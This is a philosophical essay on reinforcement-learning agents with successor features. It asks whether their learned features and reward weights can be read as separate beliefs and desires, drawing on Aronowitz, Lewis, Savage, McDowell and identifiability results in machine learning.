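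Their counterexample shows why the difference between value-predictive and reward-predictive representations matters. An agent can be in state A or B and take action a or b. If it picks actions at random, each action is worth the same in A as in B, so a value-predictive representation of the random policy can merge the two states. But the best action is a in A and b in B, so an agent that has merged them cannot act optimally in both. A reward-predictive representation keeps them apart, because taking b and then repeating a brings rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on from A, and 0, 1, 1 and so on from B.

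Lehnert and Littman prove that reward-predictive features support accurate values for every policy that the agent can state in terms of them. The features are therefore not tied to one way of behaving, but they still depend on a reward, and so on what the agent wants. In another of the paper's examples, an agent earns a reward for entering the right-hand column of a 3 × 3 grid. The features merge the three squares in each column, since only the column affects future reward. If a later task put the reward in the top row, an agent using these features could not tell the top row from the bottom. Lehnert and Littman therefore claim transfer only for tasks in which the same squares remain equivalent.

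In the example maze, a food-seeking agent with reward-predictive features and one entry per group of places would keep X, Y and Z apart only because they happen to hold different amounts of food. It could then learn weights of 1, 1 and 1.2 and turn right for Z. If the left-hand room also had a door to an empty cupboard, the agent would group the cupboard with Y, because neither has food. If it later wanted only water, it would find a reward of 1 in one member of the group and 0 in the other, and give the group a weight of 0.5. It would then value left at 0.45 and right at 0.54, and turn right, although the water behind Y is worth 0.9 from the start.

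Features that predict expected reward perfectly can still omit something an agent might care about. In a third example from Lehnert and Littman, one state leads to a reward of 0.5 on every later step, while another leads with equal probability to a reward of 1 on every later step or to no reward at all. The expected rewards are identical, so reward-predictive features can merge the two states. An agent that later came to dislike gambling could not use the merged features to prefer the certain reward.

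### Features learned without reward

One way to keep ends out of features is to train them on something other than reward. Lehnert and Littman's method imposes two conditions on the features, for each action a:

φ(s)·w_a = the expected reward

φ(s)M_a = the expected features of the next state

where M_a is a learned table of numbers that turns the present feature vector into a prediction of the next one. Removing the first condition leaves latent next-state prediction, which trains features only to predict their own successors. On its own it has a trivial solution. If every place has the same feature vector, the agent always predicts the next one correctly and has learned nothing. The method therefore needs another condition that keeps the features varied, and whatever supplies it influences what they record.

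An agent can learn features by reconstructing images. In some runs, Kulkarni and colleagues let the agent wander at random without reward and trained only its successor predictions and image reconstruction. They then extracted plausible subgoals from what it had learned, and in a four-room map these were mostly the entrances to the rooms. The agent had thus learned something about the layout that would help with almost any goal.

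Features learned this way have biases, but these don't favor the agent's goals. An error measured pixel by pixel gives the wallpaper more weight than a small glass of water, and an agent that explores at random sees some rooms far more often than others. If a thirsty agent's features omit the glass, that is because the glass takes up little of the image, not because of any goal the agent used to have. In this respect, these features come closer than features trained on reward to having content separate from desire.

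An agent that keeps training its features while it pursues a goal loses some of this independence, even if reward never enters the training directly. For example, an agent that wants food spends its time where the food is, so its images are mostly of those places. Barreto and colleagues note that successor features depend on the features, which depend on the states the agent's policies visit. They found that learning the features and successor features at the same time was unstable in practice.

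### Aronowitz on how people divide possibilities

Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of what people value lies in how they divide up the world. Her main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha sincerely disavows the religious law, and her feelings and choices are mostly consistent with that. But she still plans her week around Shabbat, counts each day from sunset, and asks at lunch whether to have meat or dairy. Someone who asked whether to have something spicy might choose a different lunch. Aronowitz holds that Masha still partly values her former way of life.

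Her target is the view that an agent's values are its explicit rewards or the expected values computed from them. She calls an agent's division of the world into states and options its state space, and argues as follows:

1. *Informational divergence.* People's state spaces carry information about their values that nobody could derive from their current explicit rewards.
2. *Causal divergence.* This information isn't random. It has intelligible causes in a person's surroundings and history.
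3. *Mere reflection* would explain the information by saying that a state space only mirrors the values in the reward system. This works if the rewards come first, both as the cause of the state space and as the best available guide to it.
4. In people, the rewards come first in neither way, so mere reflection fails.
5. *Partial constitution* is the best remaining explanation. The state space is part of what it is for a person to value something.

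The support for the first two steps comes mostly from research on how people divide experience into events. When people were asked to press a key each time a new event began in a film, French speakers tended to press it when someone changed direction, but German speakers did not. Their languages describe such movements differently. Other boundaries, such as going indoors, seem common to all people, and some depend on what surprises the individual.

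These findings show that state spaces have causes other than reward, but not that they carry information about values. Nobody would conclude that the French care more about turning corners. Masha's case would show that state spaces carry such information, but Aronowitz knows of no study that has looked for past values in present state spaces. She infers that past values are present there, since memory stores event boundaries and is often slow to update. The inference is reasonable, but the first premise still depends on an imagined case.

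Her contrast case is an artificial agent that walks through hedge mazes. Its designer fixes the rewards, a large one for escaping and a small penalty for travel time, and then chooses the state space with the best result after costs:

value of a representation = value of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

One candidate state space might be a 100 × 100 grid, and another a three-dimensional scene without colours. An agent that trimmed the hedges would need their heights, and one that cleared the paths would need the weights of the obstacles. An observer who saw only the three state spaces could guess which agent had which job. Aronowitz calls this latent value information. But the designer chose each state space to suit the reward, so she concedes that these agents' values are only in the reward. Mere reflection can therefore be true of some artificial agents.

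### When the weights change and the features stay

An agent with successor features can start on the hedge-maze side of this contrast and move away from it. Suppose the hedge trimmer learned its features from its reward, and the designer then froze the features and rewarded it for clearing obstacles. It would still record the heights of hedges and not the weights of branches on the path. An observer who saw only its features would guess that it was still rewarded for trimming, and would be wrong. The information in the features could no longer be derived from the agent's reward weights, and it would clearly come from the agent's history. Both kinds of divergence therefore hold here, at least if they hold for Masha.

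Aronowitz's text allows a reply to this. She says mere reflection fails only if one can't derive the state space from the reward signal, either at the beginning or through later learning. One can derive the trimmer's features from its first reward, so it may count as an agent whose features reflect its values after a delay. But Masha's question about meat and dairy also comes from values she once held explicitly. If mere reflection can hold after a delay for the trimmer, it seems to hold for her too.

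The two cases also share a reason for the delay. Aronowitz suggests that people keep old state spaces because replacing one would take the work of translating everything they knew into the new terms, and because new values and new state spaces could keep altering each other until something went badly wrong. The change would also have been pointless if their old values came back. An engineer who freezes features avoids similar work, because the map ψ consists of predictions about φ, so every change to φ makes the whole map out of date.

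The cases differ in what stays fixed. In Aronowitz's examples, the state space determines which situations and options a person distinguishes at all. The one-feature maze agent does distinguish the places behind Y and Z, and its map has a separate row for each. But the map has no column for water, so the agent can't count water as an outcome. It can still learn its way around the maze, but it can't learn that one of the places has become worth visiting.

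### Missing distinctions and missing desires

A Humean can object that a missing distinction is only ignorance. A man who can't tell red from green does not thereby dislike red, and an agent with no feature for water has no attitude to water. On this view, the one-feature agent wants whatever brings reward, or whatever its weight attaches to, and it goes to X out of ignorance.

Aronowitz addresses this reply with the case of Hamza, who cares about birds and always picks the option he thinks helps them most. When he buys windows, he sorts them into single-pane and double-pane, and chooses double-pane because single-pane windows are on average slightly worse for birds. Whether the glass has a visible coating matters much more. Hamza knows this but doesn't use it when he plans. If he regularly fails to think in terms that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent, because his explicit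 values favour birds and his latent ones don't. On the explicit theory, he values birds fully but fails to think about the world correctly.

Hamza isn't ignorant in the ordinary sense, so his case is harder for the Humean than the colour-blind man's. Aronowitz draws the same distinction. A person who has never heard of jai alai, a Basque ball game, can't ask whether to play it, but someone who knows the game well may also never think to ask. The one-feature agent resembles the person who has never heard of the game because nothing in it records water, so the reply from ignorance applies to it far better than to Hamza.

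A simple test supports this verdict. If an engineer adds water as a second feature, the agent needs only one visit to X and one to Y to learn weights of (1, 1), and with accurate predictions for both features it then turns right for Z. If its old indifference to water had survived as an attitude, one might expect the agent to resist the change, but nothing in it does. Masha, by contrast, might feel uneasy if a friend got her to plan lunch around spice and she then found herself eating meat with cheese. That unease would be better evidence of a surviving value than the question she asks at lunch.

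The reply from ignorance is less convincing when someone fails to learn a distinction because they aren't interested in it. If a manager has worked in the same building for ten years and never learned the cleaners' names, his ignorance also shows how little he cares. Aronowitz cites the philosopher Charles Mills on white ignorance, a neglect of the situation of non-white people that persists because those who benefit from it don't attend to the relevant facts. She also draws on Jeffrey Seidman's view that part of caring about someone is attending to them and their interests.

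The animal in the Reward Bases model, whose rate of learning about water depends on its thirst, closely resembles the manager, since its present lack of need keeps it from learning. The frozen agent is different because it lacks the distinction owing to its past lack of interest in water, and none of its present weights prevents it from acquiring the distinction. An agent that continues to train its features on reward, like the system of Kulkarni and colleagues, would acquire the distinction once water began to bring reward. That agent's features change with its ends, so mere reflection is an adequate account of them.

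Aronowitz thinks that on her view, Hamza could change either his state space or his explicit values to make them agree, whereas on the explicit theory only his state space needs correcting. She defends this with the example of Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but spends so much time with his bird-loving brother that he starts dividing the world the way his brother does. She holds that this gives Zaid some reason to care about birds, though she admits she isn't sure the claim is intuitive.

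Whatever one makes of Zaid's case, the argument is much weaker for the maze agent, which lacks a distinction where Zaid has gained one. Someone who starts to notice birds may discover something worth caring about, but it is hard to see how having no feature for water could give the agent a reason to stop wanting water. If the agent's features and its new reward disagree, the features should change.

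### Thick concepts

Philosophers have a related dispute about words such as "cruel", "brave" and "generous", which seem to describe and evaluate at once. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called the concepts these words express thick, and contrasted them with thin ones such as "good" and "right". Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and calling it cruel normally gives people a reason not to do it. A Humean wants to divide such a concept into a neutral description, which can be the content of a belief, and an attitude towards whatever fits the description.

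John McDowell doubted that the description in a thick concept can always be separated from the attitude. In "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), he argued that the things a community calls cruel may have nothing in common that an outsider could recognise without grasping the community's concerns. If he is right, removing the attitude leaves no neutral description. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka replied in "From Thick to Thin" (2009) that the two can still be separated. On one of their proposals, a thick term means roughly that something is good or bad because it has certain properties of a general kind, without specifying which ones. The evaluation then helps determine which properties count, but the analysis uses only description and thin terms like "good".

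A learned feature can be thick in this sense. Suppose a network learns a feature from people's ratings of how cosy rooms look in images. No simple measurement of lamps or cushions matches the ratings, and McDowell would expect none to. Yet if the network rates new rooms much as people do, it has found a pattern in the images that it can apply without further ratings. McDowell could answer that it has absorbed the raters' outlook through training, and that the pattern wouldn't interest anyone who didn't share their concern with comfort.

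Both sides can agree about the weight, however. Williams allowed that an anthropologist can understand a community's thick concepts well enough to predict how its members will use them, without sharing their values. Similarly, a designer can give the cosiness feature a negative weight, and the agent will then avoid cosy rooms while still sorting rooms much as the people who like them do.

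## Why the factorisation is not unique

Different features and weights can give the same values, even when every feature is purely descriptive, as food and water are. The thirsty maze agent has weights of (1, 0.9) on food and water. Suppose an engineer builds another agent whose features are the total (food plus water) and the difference (food minus water), with weights of (0.95, 0.05). Since 0.95 × total + 0.05 × difference equals food + 0.9 × water, both agents assign the same reward to every place.

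This works for any invertible matrix A, meaning any way of mixing the features that one can undo. Replace φ with Aφ, and replace w with A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A with its rows and columns swapped. Then

(Aφ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = φᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = φ·w

(Aψ)·(A⁻ᵀw) = ψᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀw = ψ·w

The first line covers rewards and the second covers values. The new successor features are Aψ because a discounted sum of mixed features is the same mixture of the discounted sums. Here are three descriptions of the thirsty agent:

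| | Food, water | Total, difference | Reward, water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features behind X | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Features behind Y | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0.9, 1) |
| Features behind Z | (0.6, 0.6) | (1.2, 0) | (1.14, 0.6) |
| Weights | (1, 0.9) | (0.95, 0.05) | (1, 0) |
| ψ(left) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0) |
| ψ(right) | (0.54, 0.54) | (1.08, 0) | (1.026, 0.54) |
| Values of left and right | 0.9 and 1.026 | 0.9 and 1.026 | 0.9 and 1.026 |

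The last column is the limiting case, in which one feature is the reward itself. Its weight is 1, and water has a weight of 0 because the reward already counts it. Any agent can be described this way, whatever it pursues, so these weights are not evidence that the agent secretly wants only reward and doesn't care about water for its own sake. Similarly, one can make every human choice fit the claim that people want only satisfaction by counting whatever they want as satisfying.

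The reward description also works badly when the agent's goals change. If the agent stops being thirsty, its weights in the last column go from (1, 0) to (1, −0.9), as if it had come to dislike water. A designer could instead redefine the feature to match each new reward and leave the weight at 1, but then every change of goals would make the map out of date, and the agent would fail the condition of separate revision.

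### What stays fixed

The reward of each place is the same in all three columns, so the agent ranks places, routes and gambles in the same order under each description. The three sets of features can also express the same range of rewards. The descriptions differ in which items they count as separate final ends. The agent might want food and, almost as much, water, or it might want provisions in general and slightly prefer food. The weights alone can't settle this, because some choice of A turns any list of weights that isn't all zeros into any other such list. Without the features, the weights show only whether the agent wants anything at all.

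The other three conditions for a clean split don't make the factorisation unique either. If the two agents start with matching maps and learn from the same experience, their maps match after every step, because the learning rule for ψ only adds and scales feature vectors. In both agents, news about the maze changes only the map, and each agent chooses correctly for new weights whenever the other does.

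Even a complete reward function doesn't settle the list of ends, and someone who can see only an agent's choices knows even less, because choices don't fully reveal the reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) classifies the changes to a reward function that different kinds of evidence can't detect. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best choices, and neither does changing the rewards for events that can never happen. A less obvious change is potential shaping. Suppose the maze agent gets an extra 0.9 for entering the left-hand room and loses 1 on leaving it. The loss comes a step later, so it is discounted to 0.9, and the two cancel on every trip. The agent now seems to like an empty room, but its best choices stay the same.

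### Probabilities and state-dependent utilities

Decision theorists have a similar problem when they try to infer beliefs and desires from choices. Suppose a woman will pay the same for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains tomorrow as for one that pays £10 if it stays dry. She may think rain is 50% likely and a pound is worth the same to her in any weather. Or she may think rain is 25% likely but a pound is worth three times as much to her on a wet day, when she needs a taxi. Since 0.25 × 3 equals 0.75 × 1, both accounts predict the same choices.

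The woman's utility is state-dependent in the second account, meaning that the worth of a prize varies with the state of the world. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derives a single set of probabilities from a person's choices, but only by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. His axioms don't rule out the second account, because in both accounts she prefers more money to less whatever the weather.

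Actual choices are not enough to separate the two. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also uses the preferences a person would have if the states had some hypothetical probabilities, and requires her actual preferences to be consistent with these. If the woman supposes that rain is 50% likely, she should be indifferent between the tickets on the first account and prefer the rain ticket on the second. We can infer from her answer what money is worth to her in each state, and then infer her probabilities from her actual choices.

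According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique answer because it depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, but a related system does guarantee one. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) uses a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose prizes are pairs such as "rain and £10". Nobody can offer rain as a prize, so the evidence has to come from asking people what they would prefer.

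The maze agent can also be described in more than one way, since doubling a prediction and halving its weight changes none of its choices. But the accounts of the woman differ on a fact, the chance of rain, and weather records could support one over the other. The descriptions of the maze agent all state the same facts in different terms. For example, a prediction of 1.08 for the total and 0 for the difference contains the same information as a prediction of 0.54 units each of food and water. Redescribing the features is therefore a problem only for the idea that the weights list the agent's separate ends, not for the idea that the map is a belief.

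### Reading the whole agent

Interpretationists hold that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation assigns to it. The philosopher David Lewis developed a detailed version of this view in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He represents a person's attitudes with two functions over possible worlds (complete ways things might be). One gives each world a probability, and the other scores its desirability. An interpretation fits if, whatever evidence the person receives, they choose an act with the highest expected desirability given that evidence.

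Since the second function scores whole worlds, it is more like the maze agent's reward function than its weights. The agent that stores food and water and the agent that stores totals and differences would score every world the same, so they would have the same basic values. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, points out that for Lewis the entire system of beliefs and desires has content, and that this system might or might not divide into "contentful snippets". Elliott compares Lewis's use of contents to the use of numbers for temperatures, since both are labels that keep track of how states relate to one another. The same warm room is 20 degrees in Celsius and 68 in Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct.

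Lewis thought that some interpretations are better than others that fit a person's behaviour equally well. If fit were the only test, an interpreter could say that someone longs for misery in parts of the world he will never observe, since this desire would never affect what he does. Lewis therefore added a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should attribute reasonable attitudes about natural kinds of thing. For example, we should take someone to want a long life, rather than to want a long life if he was not born on a Monday and a life lasting an even number of weeks if he was. We should assume the simpler desire unless there is positive evidence for the strange one.

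On this principle, food and water seem better candidates for ends than their total and difference, whatever numbers the agent stores. But in other cases naturalness gives no clear answer. A screen represents a colour as amounts of red, green and blue, while many video formats store brightness and two colour differences. If an agent likes bright, slightly blue pictures, we could say that it wants blue light and somewhat less red and green, or that it wants brightness with a bluish tint, and both descriptions look natural enough.

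Daniel Dennett gives internal structure even less weight. On his view, the intentional stance, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it will do. Either reading predicts both maze agents equally well, so there may be no further fact about which list is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces a stronger thesis from W. V. Quine to Donald Davidson, that there is never a uniquely correct way to determine what people mean and believe.

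How much this matters depends on what the competing interpretations disagree about. Davidson compared such indeterminacy to the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, but *Radical interpretation and decision theory* reports that critics doubt it is always so superficial. Lewis accepted a little indeterminacy where a person's attitudes are unsettled, as in a compulsive thief. He thought anything worse would show that we had not found all the constraints on interpretation. The same paper argues that decision theory can't supply the missing constraints. Existing theories leave the correct interpretation open, don't apply to ordinary people, or rely on information unavailable to an interpreter who starts from purely physical facts. The hypothetical preferences of Schmeidler and colleagues seem to be information of that last kind.

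An interpreter of a machine has an easier task, because she can change its weights and watch what happens. She would learn the whole reward function at every setting of the weights. But two different lists of goals would still be equally good, because both imply the same choices at every setting.

### Looking at the parts

Realists about representation think attitudes are particular states inside the agent. The content of such a state depends on what it tracks, how the agent came to have it and what it does. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea explains representation partly through functions that come from natural selection or learning. Schroeder's reward theory of desire is also realist, because it identifies a desire with the way a particular representation feeds into the reward signal.

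A realist can say that the two maze agents want different things even though they always make the same choices. One has an internal number that rises with the amount of water, and that number contributes to its reward. The other has no such number, and its reward depends on numbers that track the total amount of food and water and the difference between them, so it intrinsically wants a large total and, slightly, more food than water.

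Damage would make the two agents behave differently. Suppose both are thirsty, with the weights in the table, and each loses its second stored number. The agent that stores food and water keeps only food, so it values left at 0.9 and right at 0.54 and turns left. The agent that stores the total and the difference keeps only the total, so it values left at 0.855 and right at 1.026 and turns right. It also no longer distinguishes X from Y.

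This shows how each agent stores its information, but an agent need not want the things its memory is organised around. A baker might record each day's total sales and the difference between bread and cake sales, instead of a figure for each. If she lost her record of the differences, she would no longer know which to bake more of, but that wouldn't mean she had wanted a large difference for its own sake.

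Realism also gives an odd result when the parts of a system mix several things. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from one monkey in which most dopamine neurons responded to both juice and banana, in different proportions. If each of these neurons stood for a separate end, the monkey would want many peculiar mixtures of juice and banana. More plausibly, the neurons jointly represent both kinds of reward, but then the realist also has to interpret the group as a whole, which can be described in more than one way.

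### Whether learning history selects one division

An agent's history might settle the factorisation where its present structure doesn't. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) starts from the idea that a trait has a function when natural selection or learning preserved it because of its effects. On this account, a combination of network weights has the function of doing whatever led training to keep it. Goals belong to whole systems and require more than functions do. To have a goal, a learning system must use information about how its outputs affect later inputs and reward, and must change in ways that tend to increase reward over a whole episode.

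For Butlin, an image classifier has a function but no goal, because its feedback gives the correct label for each image and its answers don't affect which image comes next. The same applies to reward weights that an agent fits by least squares. The feedback gives the correct reward for each feature vector, and the fitting ignores what the agent's actions lead to. So the weights have the function of predicting reward, while any goal belongs to the agent that combines the weights with its map and acts.

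On Butlin's account, the agent's goal is greater reward, and the reward is the same in every description of the agent. The account therefore doesn't divide the goal into wanting food and wanting water. Butlin also says the account isn't meant to explain what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so it leaves room for a more detailed list of goals.

A finer list might come from the functions of the individual weights, since learning shapes them differently in different descriptions. Suppose three agents all value only food, but each uses a different pair of features from the table. Each visits Z, expects a reward of 0.6 and receives 1.14. With the one-step rule for fitting weights and a learning rate of 0.5, each then values food and water as follows:

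| Features stored | Implied worth of food | Implied worth of water |
|---|---|---|
| Food, water | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| Total, difference | 1.32 | 0.32 |
| Reward, water | 1.31 | 0.44 |

The agents disagree after one visit because the rule corrects each weight in proportion to its feature, so the choice of features affects which things get credit for a surprise. With enough varied experience of consistent rewards, and a suitable learning rate, they would all eventually agree. Least squares doesn't reveal the choice of features, because its fitted predictions are the same for any invertible mixture of them. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) prove this for a wider class of fitting methods in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*.

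Even the one-step rule doesn't distinguish the food-and-water list from the total-and-difference list. If the agent that stores the total and the difference uses a learning rate of 0.25 for its weights instead of 0.5, it also arrives at 1.16 and 0.16. The two agents agree from then on, because the total and the difference are only a rotated, reflected and stretched version of food and water.

Suppose an agent has spent years learning about food and water, and one night an engineer converts its features, map and weights to totals and differences and halves the learning rate for the weights. The next morning the agent makes the same choices and responds to every surprise as it would have before. A realist who looks only at present structure has to say that its final ends changed overnight, which is hard to believe. Someone who appeals to history can say that they didn't change, because the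 agent did all its learning in terms of food and water. But another agent that had learned in terms of totals and differences would now have the same contents and the same future, yet would count as wanting something else. The two agents would then have different ends even though the difference could never affect what they choose or learn, short of damage or another intervention on their memories.

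The agent's way of moving can also favour one set of features. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) proposes features whose expected next value is a fixed multiple of their present value. Each successor feature is then a constant times the feature itself, and the agent only has to learn w. Suppose one room has a unit of food and another has a unit of water, and at each step an agent stays where it is with probability 0.8 and otherwise changes rooms. The total of food and water is 1 in both rooms, so its expected next value is 1 times its present value. Food minus water is 1 in the first room and −1 in the second, and its expected next value is 0.6 times its present value.

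The expected next amount of food is not a fixed multiple of the current amount. The water room has no food, but an agent there expects 0.2 units at the next step. The total and the difference are each expected to change by a fixed multiple, so with γ at 0.9 their successor features are 10 times the total and about 1.3 times the difference. This makes them the most convenient features for prediction, but it gives no reason to think that anyone wants them. The result also depends on how the agent moves, so a change in its habits could change the best features without changing its goals.

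A better clue is how the weights vary over time. When an animal is only hungry, its weights on food and water are (1, 0), and when it is only thirsty they are (0, 1). On the total and the difference of food and water, the weights are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) respectively. If the needs occur separately, food and water therefore describe them more simply, because each need uses one feature instead of two. Lachapelle and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose each of many tasks depends on only a few underlying features. If a learner finds features that fit every task perfectly, and uses no more of them per task than necessary, those features must be the underlying ones, apart from their order and scale.

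The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and weights that vary freely rather than coming from a small set. It also requires a history in which the ends sometimes matter separately. If food and water always mattered together, both lists would need two weights each time, and simplicity would not favour either. Even where the theorem applies, it does not fix the scale of the features. Whether food has a larger weight than water depends on whether water is measured in litres or glasses, so the sizes of the weights alone don't show which end matters more to the agent.

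Regularities in the tasks can also help to separate what brings reward from what merely comes with it. An empty bowl reliably accompanies a good meal, but it is an effect of the meal, so we would want to leave it off a list of the agent's ends. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) describes a method that learns features for several prediction tasks at once, which determines them up to an invertible mixture. It then assumes that the predicted quantity depends on a weighted sum of its causes, and that its relationship to its effects differs in each task. These assumptions determine the features up to order and scale, and separate the causes from the effects.

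Even when features vary separately, they may not be ends. Suppose the trader's stock consists of many goods, some priced in euros and some in dollars, and most price changes come from exchange rates. The simplest description of how the weights vary has one feature for the stock priced in euros and another for the stock priced in dollars. These features would reflect why the prices move together, but the trader may care about neither currency and be saving for a house.
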